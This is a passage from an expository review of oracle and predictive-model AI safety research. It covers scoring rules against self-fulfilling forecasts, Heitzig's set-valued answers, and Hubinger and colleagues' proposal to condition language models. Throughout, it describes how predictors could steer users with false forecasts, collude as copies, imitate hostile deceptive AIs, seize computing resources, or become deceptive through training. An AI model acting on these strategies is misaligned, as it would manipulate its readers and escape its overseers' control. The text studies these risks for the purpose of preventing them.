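Hudson's main theorem covers any number of actions and outcomes. If every predictor knows the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the user takes the action they would have chosen knowing the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be false, but not by enough for a rival to gain by exposing them. Hudson also proves that no other form of symmetric score can achieve this, and infers that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

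A user can narrow down a long list of actions by comparing one half with the other, keeping the better half and repeating, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 actions. Vague actions are a bigger problem. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. The predictor could then steer the diner towards a cheap dish by forecasting that they will not enjoy the meal. A petrol forecast that drivers read is harder still to handle, because the operators would have to condition on what thousands of strangers will do.

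Hudson trained small neural networks to predict which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. A simulated user mostly chose the actions with the best predicted results, and the training deliberately used the full gradient, including the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. Without any remedy, the networks became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's benefit levelled off early. Under joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising.

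A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Scoring a network against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as cutting the gradient through the user's choice. Scoring two slightly different versions against each other removed the steering faster and left the user better off than cutting the gradient did. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the user picks the action the two versions disagree about. The experiments cover only steering that gradients produce, not predictors that search for high-scoring forecasts or developers who select among finished models.

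The assumption that all predictors know the same things is important because, without it, a predictor can gain by giving a false forecast. Suppose surgery has a 30% risk of death and a drug has a 40% risk. Both predictors know the first figure, but the second predictor wrongly believes that the drug's risk is 55%. If both forecast honestly, the user chooses surgery and both score zero. If the first predictor instead announces 29% for the drug, the user chooses the drug, and the first predictor scores 0.15² − 0.11² = 0.0104. It gains by steering the user to the worse treatment because it knows more about that treatment than its rival does. Hudson leaves unequal information for future work.

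### What if the predictors collude?

When the constant term in Hudson's formula is zero, as in most of Hudson's results, the predictors' scores add up to zero whatever predictions they report, so they cannot raise their total score by colluding instead of reporting honestly.

The other predictors also cannot use the score to punish one that breaks an agreement. An honest predictor that knows the true probabilities never has a negative average score, because no rival can be more accurate. Alliances among some of the predictors can even help the user. A simpler decision rule, which averages the forecasts, is reliable with two predictors but can fail with three or more, because one honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others' pessimism. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can change their forecasts together,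 because all the others can then act together against a dishonest one.

However, the score also doesn't penalise the predictors if they all collude. If they all give the same false forecast, each scores zero, just as if they had all been honest. This is a weakness if the predictors have some aim outside the score, or if they are copies of one model. A copy that expects its twin to answer exactly as it does will expect no gain from deviating, much like the agents in Xu and Hubinger's button problem. Copies also make the same mistakes, so they will not correct each other.

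### A set of answers instead of one

Heitzig accepts that a forecast can influence what happens, and wants only to stop the oracle from choosing among several self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system could pick the answer that leads to an outcome it favours, such as a more predictable one.

In the example of the startup founder, a forecast of a 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 chance of success would each be accurate once announced, though 0.8 is unstable. Her question gives no basis for choosing among them, so an oracle that picks one is deciding her future on other grounds. Heitzig therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities C and extends the reaction function to sets, so that f(C) is the chance of success after the oracle announces C and f(∅) is the chance if it declines to answer.

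The simplest requirement would be that f(C) lies in C. This is too weak, because both {0.1} and {0.9} satisfy it and the oracle would again have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 always satisfies it too, and tells the founder nothing. Heitzig asks for more. A reader might act on only some of the numbers in the set, so the set should contain the result of every such narrower reading, and nothing else:

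C = F(C), where F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Adding numbers to C adds possible readings and never removes any, so F(C) either grows or stays the same. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a smallest fixed point, a set contained in every other fixed point, and the oracle reports this set. It is never empty, because it must contain f(∅). If announcements have no effect, it is just the ordinary forecast.

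To compute the set, the oracle starts with no numbers and applies F repeatedly. Heitzig's formula for the founder gives a 40% chance if the oracle stays silent. A single announced number has its own effect, and a wide range pulls the result towards 40% because ambiguity unsettles her. The first steps are:

1. The only reading of an empty answer is silence, which leads to 0.40. The set is {0.40}.
2. The readings are now silence and {0.40}, which lead to 0.40 and 0.31. The set is {0.40, 0.31}.
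3. There are now four readings. Silence and {0.40} give the same results as before, {0.31} leads to 0.23, and both numbers together lead to 0.27. The set is {0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23}.

The next step adds 0.17, and later steps approach 0.1 without reaching it, so Heitzig's rule also includes any limit the numbers approach. The final answer is every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated points up to 0.40. It doesn't contain 0.8 or 0.9, because the iteration starts at 0.40, below the precarious value of 0.8, and moves down.

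Isolated points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. Under two conditions, the interval runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly updating. The conditions are that a higher forecast never lowers the event's chance, and that reporting a range never produces a chance outside those that reporting its individual numbers would produce. For the petrol stations, the interval runs from the counterfactual oracle's answer of 30% to the fixed point of 40%. Rounding the ends outwards, for example to whole percentages, guarantees that the calculation finishes.

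A third version treats all the self-fulfilling numbers alike. In the founder example, it starts from the silent chance together with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig calls the choice between this version and the least set a real modelling decision.

That decision affects the founder's chance of success as well as the wording of the answer she gets. By Heitzig's formula, her chance is about 22% after she reads the least set, 41% after she reads the even-handed one, and 40% if the oracle says nothing. It would be 90% if the oracle announced 0.9. A rule set in advance stops the oracle from favouring one future over another, but here reporting the least set nearly halves her chance compared with silence.

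The method needs an estimate of f for every set the oracle might announce, and for silence, but we observe the reaction only to the set it does announce. Heitzig lists this as an open question. It affects safety as well as accuracy, because the final set depends on those unchecked estimates. An oracle that overestimated the chance under silence could start the iteration above 0.8 and end up reporting the optimistic values instead.

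### Which answer, and who chooses it

The three proposals give different answers for the bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, assuming the chance of a run is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast.

| Method | Answer | What selects among the fixed points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential score | About 91%, or just under 10% with the mirrored rule | The developer's choice of formula |
| Minimising regret | 10% or 90% | Where training starts |
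| Joint scoring | A forecast for each action open to the user | The user's preferences |
| Least fixed point, as an interval | 10% to 30% | The chance without a forecast, and the designer's choice of version |

With joint scoring, the user might be a regulator who treats each possible announcement as an action. The regulator would privately ask two predictors how likely a run is if it publishes 10%, publishes 90% or publishes nothing, and they would answer 10%, 90% and 30%. It could then publish 10%, which would probably save the bank. Of these methods, only joint scoring lets someone responsible for the result choose it knowingly. Heitzig's rule would keep the oracle from making that choice, but it wouldn't let the regulator make it either.

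The methods also have different requirements. The exponential score needs only a known limit on how strongly people react, while minimising regret needs many forecasts to a public whose reactions stay the same. Joint scoring needs a complete list of actions and at least two equally well-informed predictors. Heitzig's oracle requires the most, since it must predict how people would react to answers that nobody has ever announced.

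## The 2023 proposal to condition language models as predictors

Hubinger and colleagues propose keeping the predictor that ordinary language-model training already seems to produce and changing what people ask it to predict. Counterfactual oracles, exponential scores and set-valued answers instead change how developers score a predictor or what it may report. Under the proposal, a user gives the model some carefully chosen observations, such as the title page of a research report, and the model predicts what would come next if those observations were real. If the most likely continuation is good research by human scientists, an accurate predictor will write out that research.

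The proposal works only if a pre-trained language model is a predictive model of the world, meaning that it represents what is going on and uses that representation to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, which they thought plausible for the models of early 2023 and more likely for stronger ones.

### Predicting through a camera

The idea of a camera comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others. There, a predictor forecasts the picture from a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture can look the same as if the diamond were safe. The predictor may have inferred that a thief will come, but its forecast shows only a diamond. The report looks for a way to extract what the predictor has inferred.

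Hubinger and colleagues ask what people can safely do with a predictor before anyone solves that problem. They rule out using it to choose actions directly, because someone who always picked the action whose forecast showed the most happy people could end up with people who only look happy on camera.

For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns the world into training text. People write, some of their writing reaches the internet, a program collects part of it, filters discard some of that, and another program splits the rest into tokens. To predict this text well, a model needs to represent both the world and the process. Users can therefore only prompt the model for things that could leave a trace in the data.

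Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that capable language models imitate one author at a time and need no wider picture, as a rival hypothesis holds, because what people write depends on their surroundings. A reporter's next sentence, for instance, depends on what the mayor did that morning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly, since extra detail about distant events improves the predictions less and less.

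### Observations and facts

Conditioning a predictor on an observation means having it predict as though the observation had occurred. A prompt conditions a language model, which continues the text as if the prompt had appeared in its data. Developers can also condition a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further, though it is uncertain whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor.

Conditioning involves inferring backwards in time as well as forwards. If you learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you can conclude that the treasure is there today. In the same way, a user can show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for the result a year later, and the model has to fill in the year of work that would lead to that result.

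The same observation can lead to very different predictions, depending on what other information the model has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while a model with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

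People can condition only on what the camera could show, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. They can condition on a picture of a diamond, but not on the diamond being in the vault. They can't condition on a solution being correct, only on a paper that claims to solve the problem, favourable reviews of it and signed endorsements from experts. Nor can they condition directly on the source of a text, since anybody could type "New York Times" above an article. If developers label all their training texts with web addresses and dates, a user can condition on the newspaper's address, which is stronger evidence but could still be a forgery or a mistake.

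In a small demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the title of a paper announcing a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that no single solution existed, as a real document with that title probably would have. When they labelled the paper a technical report from ARC, Christiano's research organisation, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution.

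The label changed what kind of document the model predicted. But the new text contained no solution, and nobody could tell from it whether the model was making its best attempt or only predicting a paper that makes a bold claim. The demonstration also used a single sample per prompt, from a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned.

### Whose work to predict, and from when

Hubinger and colleagues want the model to predict people doing useful work, with alignment research as their running example. A user might ask for an alignment paper from 2050, which would provide insights decades early, or for one from a version of the present in which the research had gone unusually well.

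It is unclear whether a model trained only on past text would predict the future at all. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. However, it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text from the future as fiction. Developers might fix this by training on texts in date order, so that the model always predicts forwards, or by labelling every text with its true date.

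The 2023 proposal does not firmly favor either option. The future probably contains more AI systems, which is dangerous for reasons explained below. But a full solution to alignment appearing today would be so surprising that the model might infer a strange explanation for it.

Other difficulties seemed less serious to them. The model might take the prompt for a joke or a story, or recognise it as a prompt and predict a longer prompt. It might also recognise its own writing, in which case any continuation would be a correct prediction of what it would write. They thought companies would have to solve these problems anyway, because a model that behaved like this would be no use to customers.

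### When the likeliest author is an AI

The main danger in the proposal is that the model may predict the work of another AI instead of a person's. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short essay on the future of AI and then prompted it to name the author. It answered "an AI writer". When they put the request for the author's name at the start of the text, it gave a woman's name. Earlier fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI, so this is only weak evidence that it inferred the author from its own text.

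The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. If AI systems become better than people at research, a model conditioned on brilliant research will likewise predict that an AI wrote it.

That becomes dangerous if the predicted author is a hostile AI, meaning one that would deceive people to gain power. Such an AI could publish alignment research designed to mislead its readers, and an accurate predictor would produce something similar. This can happen even if the predictor isn't hostile and is much less capable than the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow. The danger exists even if the training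 data contains no work by a hostile AI, because the model only has to assign some probability to one existing.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this possibility can take over. Let a be the probability the model gives to a hostile AI that already exists and would fake any observation people condition on. Let q be the probability of the observation if there is no such AI. Once people condition on the observation, the probability that the AI is its source is

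a / (a + (1 − a)q).

With a at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Chance of the observation without a hostile AI | Chance that a hostile AI is the source |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

If an observation is about as unlikely as the hostile AI, the two explanations are equally probable. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people should not condition on anything less likely than the hostile AI. The threshold depends on how likely the AI is to fake the observation. If only one in ten such AIs would fake it, the 91% in the last row falls to about 50%.

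The model's own probabilities are what matter here, and users may not know them. For example, people might think a nuclear war is moderately likely, while a model that understands international politics better gives it almost no chance. Users can ask the model how likely a future event is before conditioning on it. Hubinger and colleagues think this would be much harder for an imagined version of the present.

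*Conditioning Predictive Models: Risks and Strategies* concludes that predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but that people were probably safe in that case anyway. The predictions become dangerous when hostile AIs are likely, which is exactly when people need help. The proposal therefore reduces risk only if its users can get predictions from a world safer than their own.

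### Moving to a safer world

One option is to condition on events that slow down AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys the factories making advanced chips, a disruption of supply chains or a steep rise in the price of computing. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events don't have to be desirable, only reasonably likely according to the model.

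This remedy lowers the chance that somebody will build a hostile AI later, but it can't remove one that already exists and is faking the news. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such an AI existing today and 10% to somebody else building one within ten years. A user who asks for a paper from ten years ahead runs a risk of about 10%. If the user also conditions on reports of an earthquake that destroys the chip factories, which the model gives a probability of 1 in 50, and the earthquake cuts the later risk to 1 in 1,000, the total falls to about 5%. But if the user conditions on a war that the model gives a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the risk rises to 50%, even if the war would make it impossible to build AI afterwards. The best condition is therefore one that slows AI development substantially without being very improbable.

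Predicting the past can lower the baseline probability that a hostile AI already exists. A model trained only on text up to 2015 might put that probability at one in a million. Conditioning the model on an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would then leave a risk of about 1%, instead of 91%. But developers would have to give up all later data, and users could ask only about a limited period. Hubinger and colleagues think these limits could leave the approach well behind its competitors.

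Developers could instead train a model on all the data and ask it about an altered past, such as a world where a nuclear war took place in 2020. But data up to 2022 would show that no such war happened. The model might accept the premise anyway, treat the text as fiction, or infer that a hostile AI had tampered with the record. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach fairly dangerous unless people understand how the model handles such requests.

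Users could try to ensure that any AIs in the predicted world are friendly, instead of excluding AIs. They might condition on every leading company having adopted an apparently safe method of building AI, with better coordination and testing than exist in reality. This requires a good idea of what a safe method would be, and Hubinger and colleagues doubted that anyone had one. They recommended this approach mainly as a backstop in case the attempt to exclude AIs fails.

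### Splitting the work and cleaning the data

Users could also ask for many short pieces of research and assemble them. Each piece would require only a mildly unlikely condition and a prediction about the near future, so each would carry a small risk.

The pieces have to be separate, because if a user feeds the result of one run into the next, the second run starts from a world in which a year's research appeared overnight. If three successive results each had a 1 in 10 chance, their combined chance would be 1 in 1,000, which raises the risk to 50%. The risk is 1% for each of three separate runs conditioned on a 1 in 10 event. Hubinger and colleagues accept that keeping the runs separate rules out most schemes in which a model works on a long problem by building on its own answers.

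The risk still accumulates over separate runs if they are independent. If each run has a 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a user should expect about one bad run in 100, and the chance of at least one in the first 100 is 63%. Runs can also be correlated. Suppose the model assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to a hostile AI being the author, and users think there is a 1% chance that it assigns 1. Then either every run is bad or none is, so 100 runs are no more likely than one to include a bad run.

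A majority vote can reduce independent risks. If three runs answer the same question and each has a 1% chance of being bad, at least two are bad only about 0.03% of the time. This assumes that a single bad answer does no harm before the vote, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that one might, for instance if the model predicts that the hostile AI would try to break into the computer it is running on.

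A different approach is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns a camera that never records the work of AIs. It might then learn that even in a world full of AIs, the text it has to predict always comes from people. Hubinger and colleagues raise three objections:

- The filter has to be nearly perfect, because any AI text that gets through contradicts the rule the model is supposed to learn.
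- Nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its data were collected.
- A hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter. They consider this perhaps the fatal objection.

People could also accept the risk of a hostile author and look only at outputs they can check mechanically, such as formal proofs. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because people know how to verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI. For the rest of their analysis, they assume that reading text by a predicted hostile superintelligence is always fatal. This very cautious assumption explains why they judge several of the remedies so severely.

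### Asking for less

The simplest remedy is to ask only for what people could plausibly have produced. Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for more than the model can do. Suppose people would produce research as good as the model's best 1 time in 100. If a user conditions on research so good that people would produce it only 1 time in 10,000, the model can't write anything better, but the chance that it predicts a hostile AI rises from 9% to 91%. They suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, testing the model on each in turn, and stopping when its work no longer improves.

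Users could even ask the model how best to condition it. Human researchers seem more likely to make progress on that question than to solve all of alignment, so the model should be more likely to attribute a good answer to people. But users would need some reason to trust the first answer. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists, and by then a cautious company could have used up its lead over less cautious rivals building the predictor.

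The whole approach still has a limit. If no human group could do a task, conditioning on its completion practically guarantees that the model will predict the output of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years, and call this the "max human" level. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform society will still be below this level, and that people can use them to work out how to align the next ones.

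The usable limit is probably lower than this theoretical ceiling. A group that does five years of perfect work is itself unlikely, so asking for its results uses up much of the improbability the user can allow. How close users could get to the ceiling depends on the model's baseline, which no one has measured for any real model.

### Anthropic capture

The model might also give a high probability to its observations coming from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which means working out where one is likely to be from the observations one is making. The model would then have to predict whatever the simulation's operators were going to show it. A future hostile AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor, each ending in the text that the AI wants people in the real world to read.

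The model might from the start assign a high probability to being in a simulation, or that probability might rise because a user conditions on something very unlikely. The same calculation applies as for a hostile AI, but with the probability of a simulation. Predicting an earlier period doesn't lower this baseline, because a simulation can be set in any period. Adding observations doesn't help either, since a simulation could include them too. Hubinger and colleagues could only recommend keeping the conditions as likely as possible, which limits how far users can move towards a safer world.

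They therefore want the model to have a fixed physical camera, meaning that it predicts what a particular process in the world will record, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. The model can be unsure about details of the process, but what appears on a simulated website has no bearing on the prediction, because that is a different website.

The alternative is a general inductor, which weights every process that might have generated its data, including simulations, by how well that process fits the data. Solomonoff induction is the idealised version, in which every computable process is a candidate.

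Training may well produce the wrong kind of camera. Hubinger and colleagues think that a general inductor is probably the simplest kind for a predictor to represent, because a physical camera requires extra information about which processes to allow. The hypothesis that the model is in a simulation doesn't help to predict ordinary training text, so a model might never represent it. But a model that learns a very general method of searching for explanations would get the hypothesis as part of that method. A model might also consider the hypothesis and refuse to act on it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but training a model to do that would mean training something closer to an agent. They concluded that people would probably have to inspect the model's internal workings to be confident about which kind of camera it has.

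When this part of the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum, an online forum, the alignment researcher Jacob Pfau thought two of its claims conflicted. Hubinger and colleagues had written that pre-training gives a model little incentive to understand how it fits into the world, but they also worried about anthropic reasoning. Pfau also expected the incentive to grow as companies cleaned their training data more strictly. Hubinger replied that such understanding does matter in pre-training, but less than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts in the world. Pfau's point about cleaning has some force, because cleaning is part of the process that produces the data the model learns to predict. A model that learns in detail how people chose its data is already learning something about its own training.

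### Could it compete?

A safe method has little effect if companies prefer a more capable unsafe one. Hubinger and colleagues argued that predictors would be cheap to build, because the most capable systems of the time were language models and the vast majority of the computing power went into pre-training them. They expected the need to choose conditions more carefully than usual to be only a modest burden on users. The argument depends on fine-tuned models still being predictors. If they are not, developers would have to give up fine-tuning or change it substantially.

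The restriction to predicting humans has greater drawbacks. A model that predicts a helpful human assistant will claim to be human when a customer asks. This is confusing, and a proposed European law would have restricted it. The model could instead predict a person pretending to be an AI, or a second model could rewrite the answers to remove the claim to be human. Both situations are unusual, however, and might be evidence of an AI author.

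The 2023 proposal treats competition from agents, which choose actions to reach a goal, as a smaller concern. Agents can plan, but a predictor can also produce plans by predicting people who plan. A predictor wastes some effort on trivial features of text, such as synonyms and formatting, because the loss rewards predicting them correctly. Conditioning on a fixed style would reduce this waste.

Step-by-step reasoning was a harder case. Language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and the best way to divide a problem depends on who is solving it. A model predicting a person would use steps that suit people, even if other steps suited the model better. The user could ask the model to predict a person who divides problems with an AI's strengths in mind, but that makes the predicted world more likely to contain powerful AIs. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious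 problem and offer only partial solutions.

### Reception and criticism

Hudson, one of the paper's co-authors, looked back on it in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024). Most reactions had been positive, but the paper prompted little discussion, and even most of the co-authors had moved on to other work. Hudson attributed this partly to the paper's length, since it had to introduce predictive models and defend a particular way of using them.

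Hudson added an argument about competitiveness that makes the proposal look more feasible but less secure. Any agent that chooses actions for their consequences must contain a predictor, which developers might extract. A little extra software that proposes actions and rates their predicted results also turns a predictor into an agent, so a company that builds a superhuman predictor could have a superhuman agent at about the same time. The safety plan works only if the company decides not to build the agent, and Hudson thought the largest risk might be that nobody would use predictors as the proposal intends.

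One commenter on Hudson's post found the safety proposal extremely dubious, while agreeing that language models might generalise somewhat like conditioned predictors. The commenter argued that the method can do better than ordinary fine-tuning with human feedback only if models behave almost exactly as the theory describes and users understand which condition their prompt imposes. If users only try prompts until the results look good, they are selecting for results they don't understand, as in reinforcement learning. The commenter also thought that useful models probably have to know that they are AIs. A model that knows this might stop predicting what a brilliant researcher would write and instead write at the level of a much weaker AI.

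Hudson accepted most of this for the models of the time and defended the work as preparation for stronger ones. Hudson argued that companies would build larger models anyway, and that those models might predict observations that somebody had manipulated, or influence events through their own predictions. Hudson added that fine-tuning would become riskier as models became capable of deceiving their trainers.

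The commenter replied that restricting developers to careful conditioning could reduce safety. If a model could speed up safety research tenfold when developers used every available training method, those who used only careful conditioning might have to wait for a model two generations later to get the same help, and that model would be much more capable and so much riskier. This objection is strong if careful conditioning gets much less out of a model than other methods do. Nobody in the exchange had measured the difference, and Hubinger and colleagues had expected it to be small below the human ceiling.

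The danger and the remedy both rely on the model weighing explanations for what it observes. If a real language model does this only loosely, an improbable prompt may not lead it to predict a hostile AI, but a prompt about a ruined chip industry may also fail to prevent that prediction. Another commenter thought the danger remained a huge problem if future AI systems still resemble present ones, even for people who never adopt the proposal, because a pure predictor could still predict the output of a deceptive AI.

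Another comment questioned whether models would predict raw camera footage. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, expects models trained on video and other sensory data to predict a compressed internal summary, because the raw data contain too much random detail. People would then need to translate that summary into words, and the commenter suggested that the translation might mention that somebody had tampered with the camera. The translation would still have to be honest, and ensuring that is the problem Christiano and his co-authors had set out to solve.

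Hudson stressed that predictors can be useful without being conditioned on alternative worlds. A person could propose a policy, ask the predictor what would follow from it, and judge the result. This avoids conditioning on unlikely events, and the predictor only has to be better than human forecasters. But it brings back the vault problem, since the person sees only what the camera would show, and the predictor's answer also directly influences the outcome.

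## Where the 2023 proposal depended on myopia

Hubinger and colleagues rely on myopia both in their definition of a pure predictor and in their argument that pre-training is unlikely to produce a deceptive model. They reason that deception benefits only a model that cares about what happens later.

If either point fails, careful conditioning does not help much. A user might ask a deceptive model for research from a world without AI, but the model would write whatever served its own long-term goal. A myopic model has no such goal, but if it is not consequence-blind, it may still choose a prediction for its effect on readers.

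### Why pre-training might not produce a deceptive model

A low loss doesn't reveal what goes on inside a model, so Hubinger and colleagues compare the kinds of model that could achieve one. They set aside those they don't expect to reach human-level ability, such as a loose collection of heuristics. This leaves predictors, deceptive agents, and agents that pursue accuracy as a goal. They argue that an agent with a goal other than prediction would have to be deceptive. If it wanted more paperclips, for example, and it pursued them openly and predicted badly, training would correct it. If it predicted well instead, training would leave its goal alone.

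*Conditioning Predictive Models* then compares how complicated these models are, on the assumption that training tends to favour simple ones. Every model needs a detailed picture of the world to predict text, so the comparison covers only what each needs beyond that. A model meant to satisfy human preferences needs a lot, because it has to represent what people want, or at least where in its picture of the world to find out. A deceptive model needs only a simple long-term goal, and can work out what its developers want when it has to. But predicting text is also a simple goal for a system that already understands the world, so a deceptive model is little or no simpler than a predictive one.

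Deception could also develop gradually. A model might first acquire a rough substitute goal, such as writing grammatical sentences, and come to understand its training while it still had that goal. It would then have a reason to hide the goal. Hubinger and colleagues think this is less likely in models trained to predict, because the intended goal is simple enough to learn early.

The comparison between predictive and deceptive models becomes closer once it includes the camera, meaning the rule for how the world turns into data. A predictor needs this rule to cover unfamiliar situations, such as one in which nobody is left to collect data. The general inductor's rule is probably the simplest, but it exposes the model to anthropic capture, while a fixed physical camera takes more information to specify. A deceptive model doesn't need to store such a rule, because it can use whichever interpretation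 of its data gives it the most power. But it does need to measure progress toward its own goal, which requires something like a camera, such as a way to count the world's paperclips.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of deception depends mainly on which of these cameras is simpler. They suggest that developers collect training data using the simplest possible procedure, to make the honest camera easier to learn.

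This comparison is a weak basis for confidence. If each extra bit of description halved a model's chance of emerging from training, a 2-bit difference would mean odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the simpler model, and a 10-bit difference about 1,000 to 1. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe either camera, or even which one takes fewer. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that prediction presents the easiest problem of this kind among the approaches they consider both potentially safe and competitive.

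### Does a myopic objective produce a myopic model?

Pre-training scores each prediction against text that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues infer that nothing in this process directly encourages a model to care about the future, so training would have to take an additional step to make it deceptive. They are right that the loss doesn't directly reward long-term goals, but it doesn't penalise them either.

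Demski argued for myopia on the grounds that training weakens any part of a network that gives a worse answer now to get an easier question later. A deceptive model never does this in pre-training. It predicts each token as well as it can because good predictions protect its goal, and its predictions can't change the text that comes next. Its loss is the same as an honest predictor's, so training has nothing to correct. The loss could reveal its long-term goal only if the model could sacrifice accuracy for a later gain, as in Xu and Hubinger's button problem, but it can't do that when predicting existing text.

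Hubinger and colleagues themselves give a reason to think that the additional step may be small. People plan ahead, so a model that predicts their writing has to work out what someone with a long-term aim would do next. It therefore needs machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses that machinery only to predict. To make the model deceptive, training would only have to redirect this existing machinery to choosing the model's own outputs.

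They think this is especially likely when developers fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards those they prefer. The hope is that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, which now predicts as though some condition held, for instance that the author is a helpful assistant. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. They describe two ways in which it could fail:

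- At first, the model predicts a very helpful character. But predicting one character takes much less knowledge than predicting text in general, so training might strip away the rest and leave the character's planning in control of the model.
- A prompt gives the model its condition from outside, while a fine-tuned model has to store it. If the condition is complicated, it may be simpler to store a long-term goal and work out which behaviour earns the reward.

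Developers can make the stripping-away less likely by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning, or by penalising the model for moving far from its original predictions. Either way, the model still has to be able to predict in general, but the condition is no simpler to store.

RLHF is also less myopic than pre-training. The reward usually covers a whole answer, so training credits an early word for the later sentences that word makes possible.

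Users can't easily catch a deceptive model by checking its work, because the research they ask for comes from people who never existed. They can check whether events in the predicted world unfold plausibly, but Hubinger and colleagues think relying on such checks is risky. The model might predict which answers people will check, cause harm with a single answer, or deceive on the chance that nobody will check.

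### A myopic model can still steer

Hubinger and colleagues infer that if pre-training produces a myopic model, the model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, but a later part of their paper undermines this. A capable predictor has to manage its own resources, for instance by deciding which parts of a problem to examine closely. If it counted the world's computers among those resources, even a myopic model might take them over to improve the one prediction it was working on.

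To exclude this, the model has to draw the boundary between itself and the world in the right place. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tell from a model's behaviour whether it does, at least without deceiving the model about its situation. They hope that the right boundary is the more natural one to learn, or that people will be able to inspect the model's internals.

A model can also influence the world through its readers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine developers who train a model on past share prices and news, ask it for the price of a share in a year, and trade on the answer. If the model takes this into account, it can forecast a fall, which makes the price fall by leading people to sell. A model that myopically maximises its accuracy has an incentive to find a fixed point at which the outcome is nearly certain once people have read the forecast. In many cases,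 it would do even better with a forecast that isn't quite a fixed point, like the forecast of zero for the petrol stations. They add that such a forecast need not match the model's beliefs, so it could be useless as well as dangerous.

They worry about where this leads because predictable worlds are not generally good. For example, they note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

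Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also co-authored the 2023 proposal, are somewhat more hopeful about myopic models in their post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023). They argue that myopia is probably necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient. People who read that their plan will end badly usually drop it, so the forecast doesn't come true. A self-fulfilling forecast therefore has to appeal to its readers, but only enough for them to go along with it. The model might gain nothing by making the predicted future look better than that.

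Hubinger and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same observation. If a forecast has to look good, the model has an incentive to search for predictable futures that look good to people, and people judge complicated, distant futures poorly.

A forecast can also come true even though nobody wants it to. Every depositor would prefer their bank to survive, but anyone who hears that it has a 95% chance of failing is better off withdrawing their money. Both works acknowledge this problem with shares. Readers' judgement is therefore a reasonable protection when one person can prevent the bad outcome, but not when many people react separately.

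### Why past data cannot settle the question

Whether a model would steer depends on how it generalises from its training data. Its predictions never influenced those data, so training did not reward it for taking its own influence into account. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that training did not penalise it for doing so either, because the data contain no case in which a prediction should have influenced the world and did not.

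The model has probably learned how to reason about the effects of predictions on what they predict, because its training data include people who do so. A central banker, for example, may explain why a gloomy forecast would itself slow the economy. Text written after the release of an earlier, similar model may even describe effects like the new model's own.

Rubi and Johannes describe several policies that all have the lowest possible loss on historical data. The petrol example shows how much these policies' forecasts could differ. The chance of a shortage is again 0.2 + 0.5p if someone publishes a forecast of p and 0.3 if nobody publishes one. The policies are scored by the Brier loss.

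| What the model learned to do | Forecast for next week |
| --- | --- |
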